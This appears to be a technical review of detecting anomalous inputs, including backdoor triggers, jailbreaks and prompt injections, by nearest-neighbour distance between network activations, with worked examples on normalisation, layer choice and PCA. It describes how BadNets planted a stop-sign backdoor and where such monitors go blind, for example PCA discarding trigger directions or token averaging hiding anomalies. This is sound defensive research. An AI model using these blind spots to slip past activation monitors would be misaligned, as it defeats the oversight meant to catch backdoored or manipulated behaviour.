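# Detecting anomalous inputs by nearest-neighbour distance between network activations, and how much clean reference data this needs

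## What the detector does and the ideas it rests on

Nearest-neighbour anomaly detection on activations flags inputs that a neural network processes in an unusual way. Activations are the numbers that the network's layers compute as they turn an input into an output. The detector stores the activations that the network produces on inputs known to be clean, then flags a new input if its activations are far from the closest stored ones. The method needs no examples of the anomalies it should catch, which makes it attractive when nobody knows what the next attack or failure will look like.

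*BadNets* (2017), a paper on tampering with networks during training, shows why one might examine a network's activations rather than rely on its accuracy. Acting as attackers, the researchers took pictures of stop signs, pasted a small yellow square on each, labelled them as speed-limit signs and added them to the training data of a traffic-sign reader. This gave the network a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, here the square. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the tampered pictures, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the backdoor. Yet it labelled about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

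"Speed limit" is one of only three kinds of sign the network can report, so that answer would not look unusual in a log. The researchers found the anomaly in the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan the image for patterns), where three groups of neurons were active if and only if the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. No clean sign produces that pattern, so the activations for the Post-it picture should lie some distance from those stored for clean signs. That distance depends on how strongly those few neurons fire compared with the ordinary variation among signs, and much of the engineering goes into making that difference detectable.

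### The five steps

The full detector works like this:

1. Record. Run the input $x$ through the network and copy out the activations of one or more layers as a vector.
2. Normalise. Rescale the vector, for example by dividing it by its own length, so that sheer size does not swamp the comparison.
3. Project. Map the vector to fewer dimensions. Call the result $z$.
4. Measure. Find the $k$ closest vectors among the stored clean ones, which have gone through the same three steps. The anomaly score is the distance to the $k$-th closest, $r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$, or the average distance to all $k$.
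5. Compare. Flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

If the closest stored vectors lie at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, then with $k = 3$ the score is 0.7, or 0.4 if the detector averages the distances. With $k$ above 1, a single stray stored example close to an input is not enough to make that input look normal.

The vectors are long, with 512 entries in the small image network that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and 2,560 per layer in the two language models that Ronchetti (2026) tested in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*. Their length is the reason for the third step, though many detectors skip it. Sun and colleagues measured distances directly after normalising and set the threshold so that a high share of clean data, typically 95%, passed, a procedure that requires no anomalous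 examples.

### What the defender has

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) describe the defender's position in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. The defender receives a trained network without knowing how it was trained or on what data. The defender also has a trusted set of inputs on which the network behaves normally, here called the reference set, but doesn't know what kind of anomaly may turn up. Detection requires access to the network's internals, which rules out models available only through a service that returns text.

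"Normally" here covers the mechanisms behind the network's outputs as well as the outputs themselves, and Keenan and colleagues point out that the defender has to trust both. If the network labels a picture correctly but through a mechanism nobody would want, the picture is not a clean example. Few people can inspect these mechanisms, so in practice the defender's trust will usually depend on where the examples came from.

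Clean examples may also be easier than the inputs that arrive later, because easy cases are the ones people can check. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) reproduced this gap by taking their trusted questions from the easiest quarter of each data set and their test questions from the hardest quarter. A detector then has to tolerate a harmless shift in difficulty while still reacting to the anomaly.

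Some related detectors use more than a small set of clean examples. Sun and colleagues used the network's entire training set as their reference set. kNNGuard, the prompt filter that Ronchetti examined, stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples for each task and classifies a prompt by a vote among the nearest ones, so its user must already have samples of the bad class. Results from both kinds of detector are relevant here, but they don't directly show how well a small, purely clean set works.

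An online detector scores each input as it arrives, using only the reference set. An offline detector has a whole batch of unlabelled inputs and can compare them with one another. Johnston and colleagues liken the offline setting to collecting failures and gradually getting better at catching them, and the online setting to a high-stakes deployment where even the first failure matters. Their offline detectors did modestly better than their online ones. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from the same line of work, also found that methods that evaluate whole batches beat those that take one input at a time.

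Keenan and colleagues also saw a gain. Over 25 image backdoor tests, their best online method averaged 0.93 and their offline method 0.97, on a 0-to-1 rating that rises with blocked attacks and falls with lost accuracy. They measure how the network's loss (its measure of error) on each input responds to small changes in the weights, rather than using activations, but their explanation probably applies to activations too. Triggered inputs share a mechanism, so they cluster, and a cluster is easier to spot than a single stray point. A batch with only one anomaly would therefore benefit little. The five-step detector is online in its basic form.

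### Counting hits and misses

Two measures recur throughout this literature. Suppose a detector scores twenty clean inputs and four anomalies. The highest clean score is 0.90, the next is 0.60, and the other eighteen are below 0.50. The anomalies score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55.

AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random clean input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 20 clean inputs and 4 anomalies, there are 80 pairs. The anomaly at 0.95 scores higher than all 20 clean inputs, those at 0.80 and 0.70 score higher than 19 each, and the one at 0.55 scores higher than 18. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 76 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.95.

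FPR95 is the share of anomalies accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of clean inputs, so lower is better. Here the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 clean inputs, which puts it just above 0.60. Three of the four anomalies score above it and the one at 0.55 is accepted, so FPR95 is 25%. The "false positive" in the name is an anomaly accepted as clean, because researchers in this area count clean inputs as the positives. The false alarm rate, which is the share of clean inputs flagged, is 5% because the threshold is set to accept the other 95%.

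The FPR95 can change while the AUROC stays the same. If all four anomalies had scored 0.80, each would have scored higher than 19 of the 20 clean inputs. The AUROC would still be 0.95, but the FPR95 would have dropped to 5%. Neither measure is enough to tell whether a detector is usable. At an FPR95 of 5%, a service with a million clean inputs a day would get 50,000 daily false alarms.

### Where the method comes from

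The core idea is older than deep learning and comes from database research. In 1998 Knorr and Ng, in *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets*, counted a point as an outlier if no more than $k$ other points lie within a distance $d$ of it. This definition needs no statistical model of the data, but the user had to find a suitable $d$ by trial and error, and it gave no ranking. Two years later Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, dropped $d$ and ranked every point by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, which is the score in step 4. One of their examples was credit-card fraud, since purchases on a stolen card are unlikely to resemble the owner's earlier ones. Their method looks for the oddest points within a single collection and uses no separate set known to be clean.

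In 2018 two groups applied such comparisons to activations inside neural networks. Papernot and McDaniel, in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked up a test input's nearest training examples at every layer and checked whether their labels agreed with the network's prediction. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, clustered the activations of suspect training data to find the poisoned examples, without using any trusted data. In 2022 Sun and colleagues showed that nearest-neighbour distance alone, without labels, was competitive with established scores on image benchmarks.

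The detector's other source is AI safety research. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center on joint work with Mark Xu, considers a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict that the diamond will appear on camera because it will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. Christiano and Xu propose to collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, find an explanation of how the model arrives at its prediction in those situations, and then check whether the same explanation applies to each new input.

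Let $f$ map an input to some measurable property of the network's output, and let $D$ be a set of clean inputs on which $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. The output on a new input $x^*$ is a mechanistic anomaly if the reasons that explain the variation on $D$ leave much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ unexplained. This can happen even when $x^*$ itself looks ordinary.

Christiano conceded that he and Xu did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". The nearest-neighbour detector avoids the problem by using a much cruder rule, which treats two inputs as handled for the same reason when their activations are close. Nothing in the formulation guarantees that this works, but there is some evidence that it often does. Chen and colleagues projected activations from the last hidden layer onto three dimensions and found that poisoned and legitimate examples with the same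 label formed two visibly separate clusters. EleutherAI tried more mechanistic features, based on estimates of how much changes to a network's internal activations would alter its output, but none consistently beat baselines that used only activations.

### Four kinds of anomaly

People use these detectors to find four kinds of input, which overlap. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides such inputs by what has changed. In a semantic shift, the class is new. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label for a picture of an airplane. In a covariate shift, the old labels still apply but the style differs, as with a cartoon of a cat. New classes are called near-OOD if they resemble the training data and far-OOD if they are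 very different from it. An outlier need not be OOD, since it can be a rare but legitimate member of the original distribution.

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small, deliberate change that causes the network to make a mistake. The attacker leaves the network intact and computes the change for that input or that network. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, describe how the altered input still resembles its true class in early layers but drifts towards the wrong one in later layers. With a backdoor, the attacker has tampered with the network beforehand and can then cause the error in any number of inputs by adding a trigger they chose, such as a sticker.

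Mechanistic anomalies are defined by what happens inside the network, whatever the cause. Keenan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "airplane" either because the image has the features of an airplane or because someone has stamped a checkerboard pattern on it. Mechanistic anomalies include triggered backdoors, but also cases without an attacker. For example, Johnston and colleagues' language models answer correctly when a prompt contains a name like Alice and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a name like Bob. Both methods often give the same answer, so the output doesn't show which one the model used. Even on those questions, a detector that measured distance from the average clean activation (not from nearest neighbours) reached a mean AUROC of 0.83 on the model Mistral 7B, compared with 0.79 on questions where the answers differed.

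In that result, the detector may have reacted to the name rather than the rule of thumb. The original data sets used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues used sixteen names of each type and tested on names absent from the trusted set, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

### Why unusual does not mean harmful

Such a detector measures only how much an input differs from the reference set, which doesn't establish whether the input is dangerous. ARC's post illustrates this problem with its own proposal. If the clean set contains no attempted burglaries and an AI system later protects the diamond from a real thief with a clever new defence, the diamond stays on camera for a reason that never occurred in the clean set. The detector may then give the defence as high an anomaly score as it would give tampering.

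More ordinary differences, such as input length, have the same effect. Ronchetti compared harmless inputs of different lengths with the average harmless example in a bank of short prompts. In one model the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.84 for short inputs and 0.26 for inputs of more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments). The long inputs were reading passages with correct answers attached. The bank drew on only one of the benchmark's six sources, so a change of subject matter may account for part of the drop, but that difference would also be harmless.

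Some work merges the two ideas by definition. *Trust The Typical* (2026) models only safe prompts and groups adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries into one "harmful" class. This can be a reasonable policy for a product with a narrow purpose. But stopping an off-topic question then counts as much towards a detector's score as stopping an attack, so a good score is weak evidence that the detector stops attacks.

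The reverse error also occurs. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that tell dogs from cats, so the activations for dogs and cats overlapped in the last layer, and a distance-based score reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Li and colleagues conclude that such methods test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, when the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. This objection is hard to escape for OOD detection. It is weaker for mechanistic anomaly detection, where the question is how the network processed the input, because this network processed many of the dogs much as it processes cats.

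## Choosing and normalising the activations

Distances between activations can only reflect differences that the recorded activations contain. This is why dogs were so hard to detect for a network that processed many of them like cats. Anyone building a detector therefore has to choose early which layer to record and, in a language model, which token. The vectors also need rescaling, and doing this incorrectly can make the detector worse than guessing.

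Sun and colleagues tested several of these choices in 2022. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image they recorded the 2,048 activations of the penultimate layer, the last before the class scores. As anomalies, they used images of categories that ImageNet lacks, drawn from four other collections (iNaturalist, which has photographs of species, the scene collections SUN and Places, and Textures). The detector's FPR95 averaged 38.47% across the four.

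That figure depends on how Sun and colleagues trained the network. They used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the activations of images from the same class. With the usual classification loss, FPR95 was 54.68%. A defender who receives a finished network cannot change its training, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to how the method would perform on an ordinary classifier. Sun and colleagues used the contrastive network in all their other tests described below.

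One of them compared the penultimate layer, which has 2,048 activations, with the projection head, a small extra layer that contrastive training adds to map those activations to 128. The penultimate layer gave better detection on all four collections, probably because it preserves more information. This is only weak evidence about projection in general, since the head is trained to minimise the contrastive loss, not to preserve distances between images.

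### Dividing by length

Dividing each vector by its own length reduced FPR95, the share of anomalies the detector accepted, by 61.05 percentage points to 38.47%. Without normalisation, the detector must therefore have accepted about 99.5% of anomalies, which is worse than the 95% that random guessing would accept. This means that, before normalisation, anomalies tended to lie closer to the stored images than clean inputs did.

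Sun and colleagues traced this to the lengths of the vectors, which were greater for clean images than for anomalies. The squared distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$ with an angle $\theta$ between them is

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-2\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta .$$

Long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. For example, two clean vectors with lengths 20 and 10 that point 30 degrees apart are 12.4 from each other. An anomaly of length 2 at right angles to both is only 10.2 from the shorter one, so it looks more normal than the clean vectors do. After all three are normalised to length 1, the clean vectors are 0.52 apart and the anomaly is 1.41 from each. The squared distance between vectors of length 1 is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so it puts neighbours in the same order as cosine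 distance. A detector that uses cosine distance therefore needs no separate normalisation step.

Other networks may gain much less from normalisation. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested it on 44 ImageNet models with a different score, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which measures distance in units of the clean data's spread in each direction. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. For a contrastively trained ResNet-50 it fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, but for an ordinary ResNet-50 it rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. The large gain that Sun and colleagues saw may therefore owe a lot to their network's contrastive training.

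Müller and Hein also dispute that anomalies generally have shorter vectors. In one model they examined, lengths varied widely within and between the clean classes, and any input with a short vector received a low anomaly score, whether or not it was clean. Black and other single-colour images cause little activity in the network, so they often passed as normal. Of 17 tests with such synthetic images and noise, three models failed 5, 10 and 14 without normalisation and none with it.

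Normalisation made detection worse in only three of the 44 models, by less than 3 points each. Two of the three were trained with a recipe that already controls activation lengths. Normalisation also has no settings to tune, which suits a defender without examples of anomalies. Its only certain drawback is that the detector can't detect anomalies whose activations differ from clean ones only in length.

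There is less evidence for language models. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, argues that the direction of an activation vector encodes meaning while its length encodes intensity. His detector, which does not use nearest neighbours, finds the main direction of variation among 200 safe prompts and flags prompts whose angle to that direction is unusual. Across six variants of two small Qwen models, its AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary ones was between 0.937 and 0.964. But in two of the six variants, plain Euclidean distance from the average safe prompt did almost as well, so discarding length was not essential for those two.

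### Rescaling individual coordinates

Dividing an activation vector by its length scales every coordinate by the same factor, so if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, they still dominate the distance.

One remedy is to clip the activations, replacing any value above a ceiling with the ceiling. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, this cut FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45%. They cite earlier work showing that OOD inputs can cause excessively high activations in some dimensions. The improvement is a little surprising, because extreme activations should help a distance-based detector recognise anomalies. Clipping could also make backdoors harder to detect. The trigger in *BadNets* activated a few dedicated neurons, and a low ceiling would weaken that signal.

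Standardising has the opposite effect on such neurons. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, record how a language model's activations change from one layer to the next. From each coordinate of this change they subtract the clean mean and then divide by the clean standard deviation:

$$s_\ell=\left\lVert\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert,\qquad \delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell ,$$

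where $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$. Their reason is that the most telling anomalies appear in coordinates that hardly vary on clean inputs. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift of 1 counts as ten standard deviations. In a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, the same shift counts as a tenth of one. A neuron that is almost silent on clean inputs and fires on a trigger would therefore contribute a great deal.

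With 200 clean examples, the full detector reduced the average success rate of backdoor attacks to 0.9% on one model and 0.7% on another, at false alarm rates of about 15%. It measures distance from an average of clean activations rather than from neighbours, but the same rescaling could precede a nearest-neighbour search. If a neuron happens to output zero on all 200 examples, its estimated standard deviation in $\sigma_\ell$ is also zero, and the division fails unless the builder sets a minimum.

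### Which token to record

An image classifier's penultimate layer produces one vector per image, but each layer of a language model produces one per token, so a 500-token prompt yields 500 vectors per layer. Most detectors reduce these to one vector by keeping the last token's or by averaging across tokens.

The last token is a natural choice because only its activations can draw on the whole prompt. In these models, a token's activations can draw only on that token and the ones before it. Min and colleagues and Llorente-Saguer both use the last token. Its activation vector is also available before the model writes anything, so a detector can block the whole reply.

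Averaging is common too. *Analyzing Multi-Layer Visual Representations of Large Vision-Language Models for Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, averages over tokens at each layer it compares. But *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows with a toy example that an average can hide an anomaly completely. Each clean sequence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each anomalous sequence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No anomalous token is near a clean one, yet both kinds of sequence average to roughly (0, 0).

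They then tested a model that summarises BBC news articles on text from four other sources. The Mahalanobis distance between average vectors had a mean FPR95 of 39.69%, and nearest-neighbour distance did worse, at 60.56%. Their own method, which learns from clean data to give some tokens more weight, reached 4.67%. The hardest source was another news collection, from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where 99.39% of articles were accepted as normal using nearest-neighbour distance and 12.88% using the learned weighting.

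Much of this gain probably comes from the weighting, because the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance when the weights are equal and there are enough components. But Hofmann and colleagues learned the weights from the summariser's training data, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred clean examples would be enough. The gap was also smaller for vectors from the model's output side, where nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 38.98% and the learned weighting had 16.26%.

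### Which layer to record

Most work on OOD detection in image classifiers uses the penultimate layer. The choice is less obvious for language models, where the best layer seems to depend on the type of anomaly. Min and colleagues report preliminary evidence that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) cause the largest deviations in early layers, while prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model has to process) cause the largest deviations in middle layers. The best layers for detecting backdoors were the middle ones in Llama-3 but late ones in Gemma-2 and Qwen.

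The last layer can be a poor choice. *HiProbe-VAD* (2025) examined a language model that also processes video, using footage with and without violence or crime. Normal and anomalous clips separated best around layer 20 and mixed again by the output layer (31). A plausible reason is that the last layers mainly prepare the next word and no longer need much of the information about the input.

In other cases the choice of layer hardly matters. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) detects hallucinations (made-up statements in a model's output) by a method unrelated to nearest neighbours. The method performed almost equally well at all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and all 42 of Gemma-2-9B, and slightly better near the middle. In the models that Llorente-Saguer tested, AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across 24 layers.

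Llorente-Saguer picked the best layer using the same harmful prompts on which he then reported results. Performance varied little between layers, which limits how much this can have inflated the results. But a defender who doesn't know what the anomalies look like can't choose a layer this way, because clean data alone don't show where an anomaly will stand out. If only one layer can be used, somewhere from the middle to the last quarter of a language model is a reasonable guess, though the early-layer jailbreaks would be an exception. The alternative is to use many layers.

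### Combining layers

Distances from different layers of a language model need a common scale before they are added, because the vectors grow with depth. In the usual design, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and Llorente-Saguer notes that the length of this total rises from layer to layer. This growth is harmless when comparing vectors from the same layer, but the late layers would dominate a sum of raw distances.

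*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) converts each layer's score to a p-value, which makes scores comparable across layers whatever their original units. At each layer, the method finds an image's nearest neighbours, counts their labels, and measures how far these counts depart from the usual ones for images with the same predicted class. The score is therefore based on the neighbours' labels rather than their distances. The p-value is the share of clean images whose departure is at least as large.

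They tried two ways to merge the p-values $p_1,\dots,p_L$. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms, and the harmonic mean method adds up the reciprocals:

$$F=-\sum_\ell \ln p_\ell,\qquad H=\sum_\ell \frac{1}{p_\ell}.$$

Higher values of both $F$ and $H$ indicate a more anomalous input. If three layers all give 0.2, $F$ is 4.8 and $H$ is 15. If two layers give 0.5 and one gives 0.01, $F$ is 6.0 and $H$ is 104. Fisher's method thus lets moderate evidence from many layers add up, while the harmonic mean depends mostly on the most extreme layer. Fisher's method did slightly better in most of their tests, even though it wrongly assumes that the layers are independent. This error matters less if the builder sets the threshold from the combined scores of clean inputs, because the false alarm rate then doesn't depend on the assumption.

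Raghuram and colleagues also compared detection using all layers with detection using only the last few, on adversarial examples from two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner (CW). The table gives average precision, which approaches 1 when nearly all high-scoring inputs are anomalies.

| Layers used | House numbers, PGD | House numbers, CW | Small photographs, PGD | Small photographs, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
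| Last | 0.635 | 0.914 | 0.740 | 0.966 |
| Last two | 0.644 | 0.921 | 0.741 | 0.969 |
| Last three | 0.685 | 0.939 | 0.747 | 0.966 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.963 | 0.771 | 0.966 |

Using all layers helped in three of the four cases. The exception is consistent with the design of the CW attack, which works on the last layer's class scores and so leaves clear traces there. The comparison covers only the final layers, so a well-chosen middle layer might have done as well as all the layers together.

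P-values are coarse when clean data are scarce. With 200 clean examples, the smallest non-zero p-value is 1/200, and an input slightly beyond the clean range gets the same p-value as one far beyond it. Min and colleagues avoid this by standardising each layer's score with its clean mean and standard deviation. They then compute a Mahalanobis distance over the vector of layer scores, which accounts for the tendency of neighbouring layers' scores to rise and fall together. Their models have 28 to 48 layers, and 200 examples are too few to estimate all the correlations stably, so they use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler one.

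Ranks are another common scale. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, store 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer they sort all 1,600 by distance to the new prompt and record the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. This doesn't work with a purely clean reference set, because the ten nearest benign prompts would always have ranks 1 to 10. A defender with only clean examples has to use something like p-values or standardised scores.

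Combining layers can also dilute a strong signal. For one backdoor in a 48-layer Qwen model, the best single layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.989, but Min and colleagues' combined score still missed 10% of the attacks. They attribute this to the combined score making too little use of a peak in the late layers.

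## Reducing the number of dimensions

After choosing and rescaling the activations, a builder can compare the full vectors or first project them to fewer dimensions. Builders usually project because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar, irrelevant directions add noise, and long vectors are slow to search. These problems are often less severe than the length of the vectors suggests, and projecting can remove the only direction in which an anomaly stands out.

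### Why distances bunch together

Relative contrast measures how much distances differ. If the stored vectors nearest to and farthest from a new input lie at distances $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$, it is

$$C=\frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}} .$$

In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues showed that under a broad set of conditions, the distance to the nearest point approaches the distance to the farthest as the number of dimensions grows, so $C$ tends to zero. In their experiments, this effect could appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

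If 1,000 stored vectors have coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, a typical new vector in two dimensions is about 0.06 from its nearest neighbour and about 4.5 from the farthest stored vector, so the contrast is above 70. In 2,048 dimensions, these distances are about 61 and 67, and the contrast is 0.09.

When there are many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours can also be far from it. In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) consider 50,000 points spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains ten of them needs sides of about 0.9958, because $0.9958^{2048}\approx 10/50{,}000$. It therefore covers almost the full range of every coordinate.

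The detector relies on anomalies lying farther from their nearest neighbours than clean inputs do. It never uses the farthest stored vector, so low contrast doesn't by itself make it fail. But directions that carry no information about the anomaly make the difference in distance harder to detect. In the example with independent coordinates, the squared distance between two clean vectors averages $2d$ in $d$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$. If an anomaly is shifted by 5 along one coordinate, its average squared distance from a clean vector is 25 higher. That is 2.8 standard deviations in 10 dimensions, which is easy to notice, but only 0.28 in 1,000 dimensions.

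Ghosal and colleagues also derive a bound for detectors that estimate the density of clean data from the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. Let $\Delta(m)$ be the true difference in average density between clean and anomalous regions in $m$ dimensions, and $\hat\Delta(m)$ the difference that the detector estimates from $N$ stored vectors. Then

$$\hat\Delta(m)\ \ge\ \Delta(m)-O\!\left(\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m}+k^{-1/2}\right).$$

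With $k=10$ and $N=1{,}000$, the term $(k/N)^{1/m}$ is 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.63 in ten and 0.998 in 2,048. A reference set a thousand times larger lowers it to 0.32 in ten dimensions but only to 0.994 in 2,048, so extra clean data barely improve the guarantee in 2,048 dimensions. The guarantee is only a lower bound, so detection may still work when the guarantee is weak. Reducing the number of dimensions doesn't always help, because $\Delta(m)$ shrinks if the discarded dimensions contained useful information.

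Faster search is a weak reason to project activations onto fewer dimensions when the reference set is small. Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000) note in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* that a high-dimensional query has to read almost all of a traditional search index, so scanning every stored vector is faster. But scanning 1,000 vectors of 2,560 entries takes only about 2.6 million multiplications, while a language model with vectors of that length performs billions for each token. Search speed matters more for a system like the one in *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022), which looks for unknown objects in road scenes and searches 100,000 stored vectors for each small region of an image.

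### Why the length of the vector is a poor guide

The calculations above assume that every direction varies equally and independently, which is close to the worst case. In *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger object that arguments against high-dimensional neighbour searches rest on over-restrictive assumptions. For instance, if all the vectors lie on a flat ten-dimensional surface, their distances behave like those of ten-dimensional data, however many entries each vector has.

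What matters is the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. A related quantity is easier to calculate. If the data vary independently and normally along each direction $i$, with variance $\lambda_i$, then the standard deviation of the squared distance between two vectors, divided by its mean, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

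The length of the vector doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose ten directions have a standard deviation of 1 and 2,000 others have a standard deviation of 0.05. The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is then about 22, so distances bunch together roughly as they would in 22 dimensions. The 2,000 low-variance directions add a nearly constant amount to every squared distance and hardly affect which vectors are nearest, so removing them would help little.

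Standardising the coordinates helps the detector notice neurons that are normally silent, but it can also raise $d_{\text{eff}}$. If each direction in the example is a coordinate, standardising gives all 2,010 the same variance, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ rises to 2,010. The builder therefore has to choose between sensitivity to low-variance directions and resistance to their noise.

Real activations may be closer to the favourable case. Galesso and colleagues plotted nearest-neighbour distances between their features, which have 384 entries in two of the networks, and the distances did not concentrate around a single value. These distances also separated known from unknown objects better than scores computed from the network's output.

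### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference set varies most. The builder subtracts the mean $\mu$ from the stored vectors, computes their covariance matrix, and keeps the $m$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $V$. Every vector $x$, whether stored or new, then becomes

$$z=V^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

Since $\mu$ and $V$ stay fixed after fitting, placing a new input takes one matrix multiplication and always gives the same result.

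The main setting is $m$, the number of components kept. Builders often set it indirectly by choosing what share of the variance to keep, such as 99%. A small reference set also limits $m$, because $n$ stored vectors can vary in at most $n-1$ directions. With 200 examples, PCA can find at most 199 components, even if the vectors have 2,560 entries. Keeping all 199 leaves the distances between stored vectors unchanged, but a new input's vector loses any part that lies outside those directions.

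This loss can hide an anomaly completely. Suppose that clean data have two coordinates centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 on the first axis and 0.1 on the second. A test point at (0, 1) is ten standard deviations from the centre on the second axis. The first principal component is the first axis, which accounts for 99.99% of the variance, so a rule that retains 99% of the variance would keep only that component. The projection maps the test point to 0, the centre of the clean data, and the detector gives it about the lowest possible score.

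Without the projection, the result depends on how many clean points are stored. If the data are normally distributed and 1,000 points are stored, the test point is about 0.8 from its nearest neighbour, farther than over 99% of clean inputs are from theirs. With 50 stored points, the gaps along the long axis are wider, and about one clean input in eight is farther from its nearest neighbour than the test point is. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would therefore accept the test point. Standardising both axes would fix this case, because it moves the test point to (0, 10).

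The neurons dedicated to the *BadNets* trigger vary little on clean inputs, so PCA fitted to clean data would probably discard them too.

### Measuring what the projection removes

The discarded part of a vector can serve as a score. The residual is the distance from the input to the surface that PCA keeps:

$$e(x)=\left\lVert (x-\mu)-VV^{\top}(x-\mu)\right\rVert .$$

In the example, $e$ is 1 for the test point and typically about 0.1 for clean points, so the anomaly is obvious again. But the residual has the opposite weakness, because it ignores distance along the long axis. A point at (60, 0) is six standard deviations from the mean on that axis and has a residual of zero.

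Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, based a detector on the residual alone. They fitted a flat surface to the training set's activations using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and compared each new input's residual with those of held-out clean examples. Held-out examples matter when the reference set is small. If a builder keeps all the components that 200 examples allow, those examples all have residuals of zero, while new clean inputs have nonzero residuals.

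One study tested surfaces that kept 90%, 95%, 99%, 99.9% and 100% of the variance, on three image classifiers and a network that labels parts of speech. Keeping 99% gave the best median result and the least variation between tests. Keeping 100% gave the worst median, which is unsurprising because a surface that covers all directions leaves almost no residual to measure.

They also measured the Mahalanobis distance inside the surface, which ignores the residual. On average, the residual's area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.074 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In some tests, however, the residual did better by as much as 0.5, and the distance inside the surface never had a comparable advantage.

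Each score detects anomalies that the other misses, so it makes sense to use both. The full squared distance between an input $x$ and a stored vector $r$ is the squared distance inside the surface plus the squared distance between their discarded parts. A nearest-neighbour detector that projects with PCA keeps only the first term. Computing the residual as well takes little extra work, and the two scores can then be combined through p-values, as with scores from different layers.

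### Random projection

A random projection doesn't depend on the data. The builder chooses $m$ and a random seed, fills an $m\times d$ matrix $R$ with independent normal random numbers of variance $1/m$, and computes $z=Rx$ for every vector. The builder has to use the same matrix for stored and new vectors, so they save the matrix or the seed.

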